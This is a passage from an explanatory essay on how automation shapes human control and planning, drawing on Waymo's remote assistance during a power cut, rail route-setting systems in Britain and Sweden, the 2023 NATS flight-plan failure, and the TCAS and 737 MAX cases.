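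The power cut also broke the formula's assumption that vehicles are independent. All the cars in the area met dark traffic signals during the same hours, so a team large enough for an average day could not count on only some of them needing help at once. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others. A late answer to one car can then hold up several more, and someone might have to free the cars in a particular order, which may be hard for assistants who treat each car as a separate case.

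The clearest sign that the requests also used up time for higher-level decisions comes from Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that emergency managers had called the hotline 31 times during the power cut, and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had delayed answers on the hotline too. The callers could have told Waymo which streets to avoid, which would have been more useful for directing the fleet than another answer about a single junction.

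There is weaker evidence that the queue delayed the decision to suspend the service. Waymo made that decision almost an hour after requests surged, but told the hearing that it had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Waymo also has separate incident managers, who may have had time to think while the assistants were overloaded. The case is therefore clear evidence of how a queue forms, but only suggestive evidence that the queue displaced planning.

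In response to the power cut, Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of waiting times, called for regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote staff (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### One instruction to the whole fleet

Waymo's main remedy was to move the human decision to a higher level of control. Staff can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which tells the cars there why the signals are dark. A Waymo manager said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also now alerts staff when these requests suddenly increase, and it described a new system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

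Before the change, assistants answered much the same question for one car after another. Now a person can recognise once that the city has lost power (level 6, deciding what kind of situation this is), and the cars apply the procedure for dark signals (level 3) without requesting help. That one action lengthens the neglect time of every car in the region. In the drone example, this would be like cutting the attention that all the drones need from 6 seconds a minute to almost nothing.

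The drawback is that nobody checks the individual crossings. Waymo introduced those checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and later decided that they no longer suited its scale. How much the change reduces safety depends on how often an assistant would have stopped a car from making a mistake, and assistants make mistakes too. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

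An instruction about dark traffic lights also doesn't help a car in a different kind of trouble. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and others stopped in traffic lanes, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Crowds and heavy traffic had made driving difficult even before the fireworks began. KQED does not mention a backlog of requests, so this may not have been the same failure, but it shows that staff need higher-level options for more than one kind of emergency.

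### What people do with the time that automation frees

Automation can free some attention. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. When the robot handled more of the driving, they solved many more problems, and the robot performed slightly better. The experiment had very few participants, but the difference was statistically significant. However, the researchers had asked the participants to do arithmetic, while people at work may use the time for planning, other tasks or nothing in particular.

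Casner and Schooler (2014) studied this choice more directly in *Thoughts in Flight*. They had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator at two levels of automation and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots classified their thoughts as being about the task at hand, about the flight at a higher level (such as planning ahead), or unrelated to the flight.

With more automation, the share of pilots' thoughts about the task at hand fell from 50 to 27 per cent, while the share of higher-level thoughts about the flight rose from 29 to 56 per cent. This is the best direct support for the idea that automating low-level work lets people think at higher levels. But when the flight was going to plan, 21 per cent of the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7 per cent when it was going badly. This rose to 25 per cent when they were not interacting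 with the automation.

The pilots therefore spent much of the freed time thinking about the flight, but not all of it. Some mind-wandering may be harmless, since a pilot whose plan is working has less to think about. The study relied on pilots' reports of their own thoughts, and thinking ahead more often does not necessarily lead to better plans.

An employer can fill a drone controller's free time with more drones, whereas a pilot in a cockpit has only one aircraft to fly. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) noted a trend in this direction among people who manage robots. Suppose that better automation halves the attention each drone needs, from 6 seconds a minute to 3. A controller with eight drones would then have 36 seconds a minute for planning instead of 12. If the company then assigns 16 drones to each controller,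 the planning time falls back to 12 seconds.

Controllers may be willing to spend the time freed by automation on planning, but managers decide how many drones each controller supervises. Without a limit on that number, handling more traffic can take up all the freed time.

Automation also allows and encourages people to turn to other tasks, which makes them less likely to oversee it or understand what it is doing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on how people work with AI systems, describes this as a multitasking effect. Planning is one of those other tasks, so a controller absorbed in tomorrow's routes may miss a problem with today's drones, as the operators who had the scheduling advice did in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

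### When the automation fails

Automation can free time for planning, but the quality of the plan still depends on how well the planner understands the situation. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on how increasing automation affects people's work. More automation improved performance and reduced workload when everything functioned normally, but people who had relied on more of it tended to perform worse when it failed. They were also less aware of the situation. These disadvantages were most likely when the automation not only analysed information but also chose what to do.

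Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The National Academies also cite the engineer Mica Endsley, who similarly concluded that more reliable automation makes the people overseeing it less likely to know what they need to when they have to take over.

Lower workload gives people more capacity to plan, as the argument about autonomy assumes, but poorer awareness means they may plan for a situation that no longer exists. For example, a controller who has not followed the traffic closely might put a new corridor through an area that has just filled with drones.

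The experiments behind the lumberjack effect mostly used simplified tasks, and the effect may be weaker in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. They did not find the expected pattern, in which more automation helps in normal operation but hurts when something goes wrong. Onnasch and several co-authors replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

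The disagreement still matters because nuclear operators differ from typical laboratory participants in ways that could protect them. They have years of training, work in crews and follow detailed procedures, so one person's lapse does not necessarily become the whole crew's. A single controller supervising hundreds of drones might have far less protection. Therefore, neither findings from nuclear control rooms nor short laboratory tasks can establish what would happen in drone traffic.

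A more recent experiment suggests that sharing control can affect people even when they have not relied on automation for long. In *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025), people had to stop an action when it became inappropriate, sometimes with an AI system that often stopped it for them. When the AI did not step in, people who shared control with it were significantly slower to stop. The task resembles a driver reacting in a partly automated car much more than it resembles planning, but the result is relevant to any design in which the same person plans and stands ready to intervene.

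The effect on human autonomy also depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. In their 2025 position paper *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke warn that software often replaces human analysis when its designers only meant to support it. The person then starts from the machine's recommendation and can slip into passive supervision. Software that only steers a drone leaves the controller to analyse the traffic. If it also analyses the traffic and proposes the plan, the controller gains more time but has less reason to think. Holmberg and colleagues report no experiment, but their distinction between supporting and replacing analysis helps to explain why two systems that save the same number of minutes could affect the controller's autonomy differently.

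### Losing the skill to direct the work

Over months or years, automation may also change what people are able to plan. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people learn how a process behaves largely by controlling it, so automation gives them less practice. When they do have to take over, the situation is probably abnormal and calls for more skill than usual.

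Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand before. Their knowledge can make the new arrangement look safer than it is. Their successors may never acquire that knowledge, because they can no longer learn it on the job.

Automating low-level control may not make people freer at higher levels. To plan for drones, a controller needs to know what they can do, including how they behave in gusts, how quickly they can clear an area and how much battery power a detour uses. A person with plenty of time but little of this knowledge gains very little autonomy, because they may make plans that the drones cannot carry out or may have no basis for rejecting the software's suggestions.

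Airline pilots provide a test, because they must still be able to fly by hand but seldom do. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Schooler and two colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they reported rarely practising them. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

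These results support only part of Bainbridge's argument. Physical skills lasted better than the argument suggests, but the mental skills, which are closer to planning, were weaker. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that people keep their skills better if they continue to think through what the automation is doing. However, it doesn't prove that wandering thoughts caused the decline, and a single set of simulator flights cannot show how good the same pilots were years earlier.

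Casner and Schooler's study of pilots' thoughts therefore also gives some cause for concern. Pilots who use freed time to think ahead about the flight may preserve the knowledge that planning depends on, but those who think about other things may lose it, which would make the freed time less useful too.

Jamieson and Skraaning's study is a weaker test of Bainbridge's argument because its nuclear operators were licensed and well trained. Their performance shows what skilled people can do with automation, but not whether people who learned the job entirely alongside automation would become equally skilled.

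Waymo's remote assistants can judge a junction partly because they have driven through many themselves outside the job. The company requires them to hold driving licences and reviews their driving history. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that half of the assistants work overseas and need only a local licence, although traffic rules differ between countries. Drone controllers have no such experience to draw on, since nobody learns to manage dense drone traffic in everyday life. The controllers in the drone workshops relied instead on years of work with conventional aircraft, much as Bainbridge's first generation of supervisors relied on their years of manual control.

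One remedy is to periodically return some work to people. The National Academies cite studies in which periods of manual work helped people stay engaged and retain their skills. In live drone traffic, however, more manual work would reduce fan-out, the number of drones one controller can handle. A controller whose 16 drones each need 3 seconds of attention a minute has 12 seconds to spare. If practice raised that to 6 seconds each, the drones would need 96 seconds of attention a minute. The controller would have to practise with fewer drones or in a simulator, and the employer would have to pay for hours in which that person handles little or no live traffic. The pilots' results suggest spending those hours mainly on predicting traffic and working out what should happen next, since those skills seem to fade sooner than the ability to steer.

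## How automated routine decisions narrow the choices above them

A controller with time, the right skills and full authority still cannot carry out a plan if the automation has no way to execute it, as with the missing helicopter corridor in the drone traffic study.

When designers automate a routine decision, such as which train goes first at a junction, they also determine which instructions the system will accept. A person at a higher level of control can then bring about only what the system accepts as a command and can execute.

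### Goals that no command can reach

The commands that the automation accepts can produce only certain outcomes in a given situation. A person can choose a goal that is not among these outcomes, but cannot reach it through the automation.

Suppose a dispatcher supervises software that routes trains through a station. The software accepts two commands: run the trains in timetable order, or hold a particular train at its signal. An express and a late local train are approaching, and the local's passengers want to change to the express.

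| What the dispatcher wants | Command that produces it | Is it in f(C, s)? |
|---|---|---|
| The express goes first | Run the trains in timetable order | Yes |
| The local train goes first | Hold the express at its signal | Yes |
| The trains stop at adjacent platforms, so that passengers can change quickly | None, because the software takes platforms from the timetable | No |

The dispatcher may have the authority and the time to choose any of these, but the designers ruled out the third when they tied platforms to the timetable. The available choices also depend on the situation. If the local train breaks down outside the station, the dispatcher still has the same two commands but can't use either to put the local train first.

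Some automation also makes its own choices when it carries out a command. If the dispatcher cannot predict those choices, they cannot count on the outcome they want when they plan, even though it may happen.

Automation can also make more outcomes possible. A dispatcher working by hand could send the local train to any platform the track allows, but if setting a route takes 20 seconds, one person can set at most 180 an hour. A timetable that needs 240 an hour would be impossible to run by hand but may be easy for software. A dispatcher who can take over one train while the software handles the rest has more choices than with either method alone.

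Lundberg and colleagues likewise write that automation "always enables as well as constrains human autonomy". To tell whether a particular system narrows people's choices, researchers have to compare it with a realistic alternative, not with a person who has unlimited time to work every signal.

### When commands from above take effect below

In 1990 the control theorists Zhong and Wonham worked out when the level below can carry out a high-level controller's commands. Their theory covers systems that change in separate steps, such as when a train enters a section of track or a machine finishes a part.

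One approach divides control into two levels. The lower level handles every event. The upper level uses a simplified model of only the important events and decides which of them to allow or prevent. The lower level then has to turn those decisions into detailed control.

The two levels have "hierarchical consistency" if the lower level can produce exactly the behaviour that the upper level plans, for every plan that is possible in the simplified model. Otherwise, the upper controller can choose some plans that the lower level cannot carry out exactly.

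A simplified model can hide whether the controller can still prevent an event. Suppose a model has a single event for "a train enters the station". The controller can stop trains from the north at a signal, but trains from the south have already passed their last signal when the controller learns of them. The model is therefore wrong to treat every arrival as preventable. The designers could fix this by treating arrivals from the north and south as separate events.

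Another problem arises when two events depend on the same control. If one signal protects both platform 3 and platform 4, the controller cannot close one platform and keep the other open. If the model treats these as two independent choices, the designers would have to add a signal or combine the choices in the model.

Zhong and Wonham's conditions rule out both kinds of mismatch. Meeting these conditions often means giving the upper level a more detailed model, which takes more of a human controller's attention. Later researchers added conditions for systems in which the controllers cannot observe every event.

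Hierarchical consistency guarantees that the choices in the model are real, but not that the model contains every choice a person might want. The station software in the earlier example could be consistent and still have no command for changing a platform.

### How good parts can make a poor whole

Even when the lower level can carry out a command, it may do so in a way that harms the overall result. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) analysed this problem for software that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

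Dietterich's MAXQ method divides a task into sub-tasks. For example, a simulated taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The top level chooses between getting and delivering the passenger, and both use the same navigation sub-task.

The programmer's division of the task limits the possible solutions because each sub-task can use only certain actions and, once started, runs until it reaches one of its defined end points. The best solution to the whole task may not fit these limits.

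Dietterich therefore distinguishes between two standards:

- A solution is **hierarchically optimal** if it gives the best overall result that the division into sub-tasks allows.
- A solution is **recursively optimal** if each sub-task does as well as it can by its own measure, given how the sub-tasks below it behave.

Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next. The room has two exits, and the robot loses one point for every step. Both exits count as equally good in the sub-task of leaving the room, so the robot heads for the nearer one. The numbers below are from a similar, simple example.

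| Exit | Steps to the exit | Steps from the exit to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The sub-task chooses exit A because reaching it takes 3 steps instead of 5. The next sub-task takes the shortest path from there, which is 10 steps. Each sub-task has done its own job as well as possible, but the trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

The programmer can correct this by making the sub-task include the remaining distance when it compares exits. The total distance is then 3 + 10 = 13 through exit A and 5 + 4 = 9 through exit B, so the sub-task chooses B. A supervisor of such a system needs a command that changes the values the sub-task compares. Without one, they can ask for the shortest trip, but the robot will keep leaving by exit A.

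Changing the costs cannot help if the structure leaves out the best option. Suppose a third exit takes 4 steps to reach and is 1 step from the goal, for a total of 5. If the designers left it out of the sub-task's options, the best possible result is still 9 steps.

Designers have good reasons to accept recursive optimality. A sub-task that doesn't depend on the wider context can be learned once and reused anywhere, as the taxi's navigation is. Finding the right cost for every exit can also take a lot of computation. Dietterich describes an earlier method that guesses the costs, solves the whole problem, updates the costs and repeats. It eventually finds the hierarchically optimal solution, but is not always faster than solving the problem without dividing it up.

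The learner can also keep the elementary actions alongside the ready-made routines. Dietterich cites a proof that one such method finds the best solution overall, but notes that the routines may then slow learning rather than speed it up. Similarly, a dispatcher who keeps manual control of every signal rules out no options but has many more to consider.

Zhong and Wonham's result and Dietterich's both show what can go wrong in principle. Testing whether it does in practice requires evidence from real control rooms, and some of the most detailed comes from railways.

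### Automatic route setting in Britain

Signallers in Britain's modern control centres have worked with Automatic Route Setting (ARS) since the late 1980s. The software reads the timetable and sets a route for each train. When two trains need the same track, most versions also decide which goes first. A separate safety system, the interlocking, stops both the signaller and ARS from setting an unsafe route, so a bad decision by ARS can delay trains or send one the wrong way but does not cause a collision.

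In *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, Balfe (2010) studied how signallers worked with ARS. Balfe carried out 24 observations, interviewed eight signallers and two former signallers, analysed eight recorded interviews from 1999, and ran an experiment comparing different levels of automation.

The clearest example of a missing command involved shunting, or moving a train a short distance, often to change platforms or join another train. These moves are usually not in the timetable, so ARS cannot set their routes and signallers have to do it by hand. At one centre, staff had permanently switched ARS off in some areas because they needed so many shunting moves there.

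Staff elsewhere worked with the system's designers to get around the problem by giving every possible shunting move its own train code and a permanent entry in the timetable. When someone enters the code, ARS treats the move like any other train and sets the route. This increased the range of outcomes staff could achieve without changing how ARS makes decisions.

ARS also did not take into account a punctuality measure that the rail industry introduced after designers had programmed the system. Under this measure, a train avoids a penalty if it arrives less than five minutes late. Signallers tried to meet this target, but one explained how ARS ranked trains: "The later the train gets, the greater priority it gets."

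Suppose one train is 4 minutes late, another is 12 minutes late, and whichever goes second at a junction loses 2 more minutes.

| Which train goes first | Final delays | Total delay | Trains less than 5 minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train that is 12 minutes late | 12 and 6 minutes | 18 minutes | 0 |
| The train that is 4 minutes late | 4 and 14 minutes | 18 minutes | 1 |

A rule that favours the later train produces the first result, while a signaller working to the new target would choose the second. As with the robot's exits, the automated decision is based on a measure of success that no longer matches the higher-level goal. Changing the software required extensive testing and a lot of money, so signallers had to correct individual decisions instead.

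ARS also restricted timetable planners. In areas without it, planners can leave out some of the codes in a train's plan because signallers know how to fill the gaps. With ARS, the software does not recognise the train if even one code is missing. Planners also seldom entered new plans for trains affected by engineering work. In one recorded case, the timetable still sent a train through a section of track that engineers had taken over.

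Signallers could have temporarily changed the timetable to give ARS a new plan, instead of correcting its decisions train by train. But the tool for this was slow and hard to use, and one signaller said that using it was nobody's job. A later upgrade made the tool easier to use, but nobody was given the job of using it. Balfe contrasts this with the Netherlands, where signallers deal with disruption by changing the timetable, and the automation then routes trains to match.

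Many signallers also found ARS hard to predict. It recalculated its decisions every ten seconds, so a signaller who asked what it would do next could get an answer that was soon out of date. To make sure of the outcome they wanted, signallers often gave up some of the automation's help by placing electronic reminders that stopped ARS from setting routes in a particular area.

One signaller worked with a simpler version that only followed the timetable and did not resolve conflicts, because there had been no money to program it for the junctions. This signaller found it very predictable. A single interview is weak evidence, but it suggests that less capable automation can be easier to plan around.

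Balfe's findings do not support removing ARS. In the experiment, it reduced workload and improved performance even though it gave signallers poor feedback. Most of those interviewed liked it, with some reservations. When something went wrong in one part of their area, several relied on it to keep trains moving elsewhere, although others found it made disruption worse.

Two signallers also pointed out that ARS let managers give each signaller a larger area. This makes manual control less useful as a fallback, since one person may not be able to set every route in that area by hand.

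The recordings and interviews reflect the problems that mattered to a few signallers at the time, and some centres have since changed their software. They are still good evidence of the mechanism because they document specific outcomes that signallers wanted but ARS could not produce.

### Swedish dispatchers and control by re-planning

Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues at Uppsala University found similar problems in Sweden. In *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time* (2004), they observed that most traffic control systems were designed to control the technology instead of helping dispatchers find the best solution for the traffic. Dispatchers often had to piece together the situation from several separate systems.

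According to Balfe's summary of the Swedish research, the automation also sometimes contradicted dispatchers' plans, and its internal complexity meant they could not predict what it would do. To avoid surprises, especially during disruption, they had to block it and take over by hand. The researchers called this "control by exception".

These dispatchers had many detailed commands, but no good way to give the automation a new plan. Much of the plan existed only in their heads. If they left the automation on, its actions might conflict with the plan, and if they turned it off, they had to do the routine work themselves.

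The Uppsala group proposed "control by re-planning" instead. The dispatcher keeps an up-to-date plan for all the trains, and the automation carries it out without changing it. In an early test of a simulated prototype, most of the 21 dispatchers were positive about it. The researchers noted that some questions could be answered only in real traffic.

The Swedish Rail Administration then decided to build a working system called STEG. *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control* (Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works. The plan appears as a graph of time against distance, with a line for each train. If two trains are due to meet on a stretch of single track, their lines cross there. The dispatcher can drag one of the lines so that the trains meet at a station where one can wait for the other. STEG calculates how the change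 affects every other train and shows any new conflicts. At the planned time, the automation sets the route.

Routine work stays highly automated under this arrangement. The automation sets the routes, but dispatchers decide which ones. It can no longer change the plan, and dispatchers now have a command that covers the whole plan.

Uppsala University's *STEG* records that the system went into operation in April 2008 at the control centre in Norrköping, for part of the main line between Stockholm and southern Sweden. The developers made changes after a first evaluation in May and began a second test period in September. By 2016, dispatchers in Boden were also using a graph system from the project, according to Uppsala University's *The professor with an eye on the human factor* (2016).

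*Future Train Traffic Control*, an Uppsala dissertation, reports that STEG's users were satisfied and that the new way of working functioned in practice. A later version, MULTI-STEG, let several dispatchers share a plan. Mistakes in how it was introduced caused some complications, but its users were also positive overall. The dissertation concludes that both systems can reduce unnecessary mental work.

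User satisfaction does not prove that the trains ran more punctually. Dispatchers also helped design STEG, which may have made them more favourable towards it. STEG simultaneously introduced a better display, new decision support and automation that followed instructions more closely, so the evaluations cannot show how much of the benefit came from each.

Another Uppsala dissertation, *The GMOC Model*, found that people considered automation most helpful when they could clearly observe what it was doing and had enough control over it. This suggests that dispatchers need both a clear display and adequate commands, since a command for changing the plan is of little use if they cannot see that the plan needs changing.

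Re-planning is also limited because signals can hold a train back but cannot make a driver reach a passing place at exactly the right moment. Sandblad, Andersson and Tschirner therefore propose systems that advise drivers on how to follow the shared traffic plan. Automation that only executes the plan may also be less helpful when a dispatcher falls behind, because the dispatcher must still decide which train goes first.

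The Swedish design might not work as well in British control centres. Golightly, Sandblad and colleagues (2013), in *A sociotechnical comparison of automated train traffic control between GB and Sweden*, warn that technology that works well in one setting is not easy to move to another.

A German project is developing a similar link between planning and execution. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Autopilot for Interlockings* describes software that would automatically turn dispatchers' timetables into valid route plans that the signalling system can execute. Dispatchers currently do much of this work by hand, including checking whether a train is allowed to use the planned track. The software addresses the problem that Zhong and Wonham studied, which is how to ensure that the level below can carry out a plan.

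### The flight planning failure of 28 August 2023

British signallers could take over when ARS could not do what they wanted. But when one automated routine failed in air traffic control, people had no manual alternative with nearly the same capacity.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how the system that processes flight plans for Britain's airspace stopped working on 28 August 2023. NATS, the company that controls the airspace, receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. NATS's software finds the part of each route that crosses British airspace and sends the details to controllers.

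The problem began with a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software found where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then searched for a point after its exit that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It selected DVL, the code for Deauville in France, but in the original plan DVL referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it.

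The software treated this as a sign of corrupt data and disconnected itself from the controllers' system. A backup took over, but it ran the same software, received the same flight plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the 800 an hour the automated system typically handled in a busy period. Controllers had up to four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and altitudes. NATS and Eurocontrol therefore limited the number of flights.

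| Time | Limit on flights through British airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 an hour |
| 12:20 | 60 an hour |
| 13:00 | 30 an hour |
| 15:24 | NATS began to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | No limits remained |

Without reliable flight data, the managers who set these limits could not safely set them higher, even though they still had full authority and the runways and aircraft were available. Staff could enter 60 plans an hour, but the limit fell below that because they had to spend most of their effort updating flights already in the air.

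The managers could delay departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, but not flights from elsewhere or aircraft already on their way. They could exempt individual flights from the limits and did so for some that needed priority.

The faulty flight plan stayed at the front of a queue, so whenever engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. They could have fixed this by moving the plan to another queue by hand, but they did not know that. More than four hours passed before NATS asked the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the answer within 30 minutes.

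Shutting down made sense at the level of the software, which could not determine whether the problem affected one flight plan or many, and sending wrong data to controllers could have been dangerous. The review found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. But the precaution to protect the data stopped almost all processing because of one flight plan. The manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had already shut down the main system.

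More than 700,000 passengers and others felt the effects, often for several days. The review put the total cost at about £75–100 million, including about £65 million for airlines.

NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months of each year to process 80 per cent of the normal volume by hand. This would cost £10.75 million a year, so after seven to nine years the company would have spent as much as the 2023 failure cost. NATS also argued that so much manual work would lead to more errors and an unacceptable safety risk.

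The review panel agreed that a full manual backup was not justified. It recommended that NATS look for other ways to keep more of the airspace open during a failure, and that it review which of its systems have backups that run different software.

On a normal day, the automation lets network managers plan for more than 13 times as many flights an hour as manual processing would. The failure is therefore poor evidence that they would have more freedom without it. But airlines and airports plan around the higher capacity, and when the automation stops, they cannot quickly rearrange their flights, crews and passengers to fit the lower one.

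## When the automation has the last word

Automation can also block a decision that a person has the time, authority and means to carry out. Aircraft, trains and cars have protective functions that intervene when an accident seems close. These functions work at low levels of control, such as the rate of climb or the angle of a tail surface, but they can undo a plan that someone made at a higher level.

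### Triggers, thresholds and cancellation

A protective function acts when a measurement, called its trigger, reaches a set value, called its threshold. Its designers or regulators also decide whether and how a person may cancel that action.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners. TCAS exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon a collision could occur. When a collision could be less than a minute away, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"). If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that one crew hears "climb" and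 the other "descend".

Protective functions differ in how much they leave to the person:

| Type of function | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decide freely how to respond | A traffic advisory, which prompts pilots to look for another aircraft |
| Command to a person | Physically disobey, though rules may forbid it | A resolution advisory |
| Soft limit | Push through it with extra force | On a Boeing 777, the controls resist a bank steeper than 35 degrees |
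| Hard limit | Nothing, while the function is working | In normal operation, Airbus's electronic flight controls prevent a bank steeper than 67 degrees |

The automation can enforce a hard limit whatever the pilot wants, but its commands take effect only if the pilot obeys them, which depends on rules and training.

Lundberg and Johansson use the "pull up" warning to show how person and machine can switch roles. Normally the pilot controls the aircraft, and the warning system is one of the pilot's instruments. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it issues "pull up". The pilot has no real choice but to obey, and so for a few seconds becomes part of what the system controls.

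The pilot still does the physical work at level 1, but the ground-proximity warning determines what kind of situation the pilot is in, which is a level 6 decision. The designers made most of that decision in advance, when they chose how close to the ground counts as an emergency.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on courses that crossed at right angles. A single controller in Zurich was handling both, as well as a delayed Airbus on another screen and radio frequency. The controller was also struggling with a faulty telephone system and noticed the conflict late.

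| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. They are almost 10 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts to instruct the Tupolev crew to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev crew begin to descend. At the same moment, TCAS issues "climb" to them and "descend" to the Boeing crew. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
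| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report that they are descending because of TCAS. The controller does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev crew. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. |

The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The two TCAS commands were also compatible with each other. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

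The controller could not have known this in time. TCAS did not send its commands to the ground, and the radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. The Boeing's descent first appeared on the radar at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

TCAS could reverse its commands only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft it would now tell to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The designers had added these conditions so that frequent reversals would not undermine pilots' trust. At Überlingen, the aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and stayed within about 100 feet of each other in altitude, so TCAS kept issuing a command that one crew was not following. Developers later produced version 7.1, partly to address problems with reversals, according to *Follow the TCAS RA* by the pilots' federation IFALPA.

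### How the priority rule changed

The Tupolev crew had contradictory guidance. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but it also described looking out for other aircraft and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. FlightGlobal reported that Russian procedure gave the controller priority over TCAS, while European procedure did the opposite.

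The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, had not made clear either whether pilots should follow the advisory or the controller. Its operating procedures left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. ICAO did tell pilots to follow the advisory over the controller in its 1997 training objectives, but these were in an attachment to a letter. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of them after the collision.

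Two wide-body airliners had nearly collided over Japan on 31 January 2001, injuring passengers and crew. As at Überlingen, a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and pilots manoeuvred against the advisory, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). The investigators' report on the incident over Japan is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

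The amended procedure, ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. The procedure also ranks the automated systems, giving warnings about a stall, windshear or the ground precedence over TCAS.

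TCAS has the last word only briefly and on a narrow question. Pilots must deviate from the controller's instructions no more than necessary and return to them once the conflict is over. The European rule, which *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* reproduces, gives TCAS priority only over the vertical part of an instruction, so people still decide the aircraft's destination and route.

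ICAO also kept the clause about the pilot's full authority. The BFU accepted that pilots should have the final decision in principle, but argued that in such a conflict they have no better basis for that decision than TCAS. Under 2001 guidance from the US regulator, a crew that does not respond to an advisory effectively takes responsibility for the safety of the flight.

Controllers must stop giving instructions that affect an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a resolution advisory. Until then, even after the rule change, they may unknowingly contradict the advisory. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send these advisories to controllers automatically.

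### The Boeing 737 MAX trim function

At Überlingen, the automation worked as designed, but one crew did not follow it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the crews could not overcome automation that was acting on false information.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they are mounted further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, these engines made the control column lighter to pull than regulations allowed, so Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots then had to pull harder to raise the nose, so in normal use MCAS worked much like a soft limit.

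According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), the original version responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, as measured by a single sensor. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and the angle that triggered it varied with speed. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took about nine seconds.

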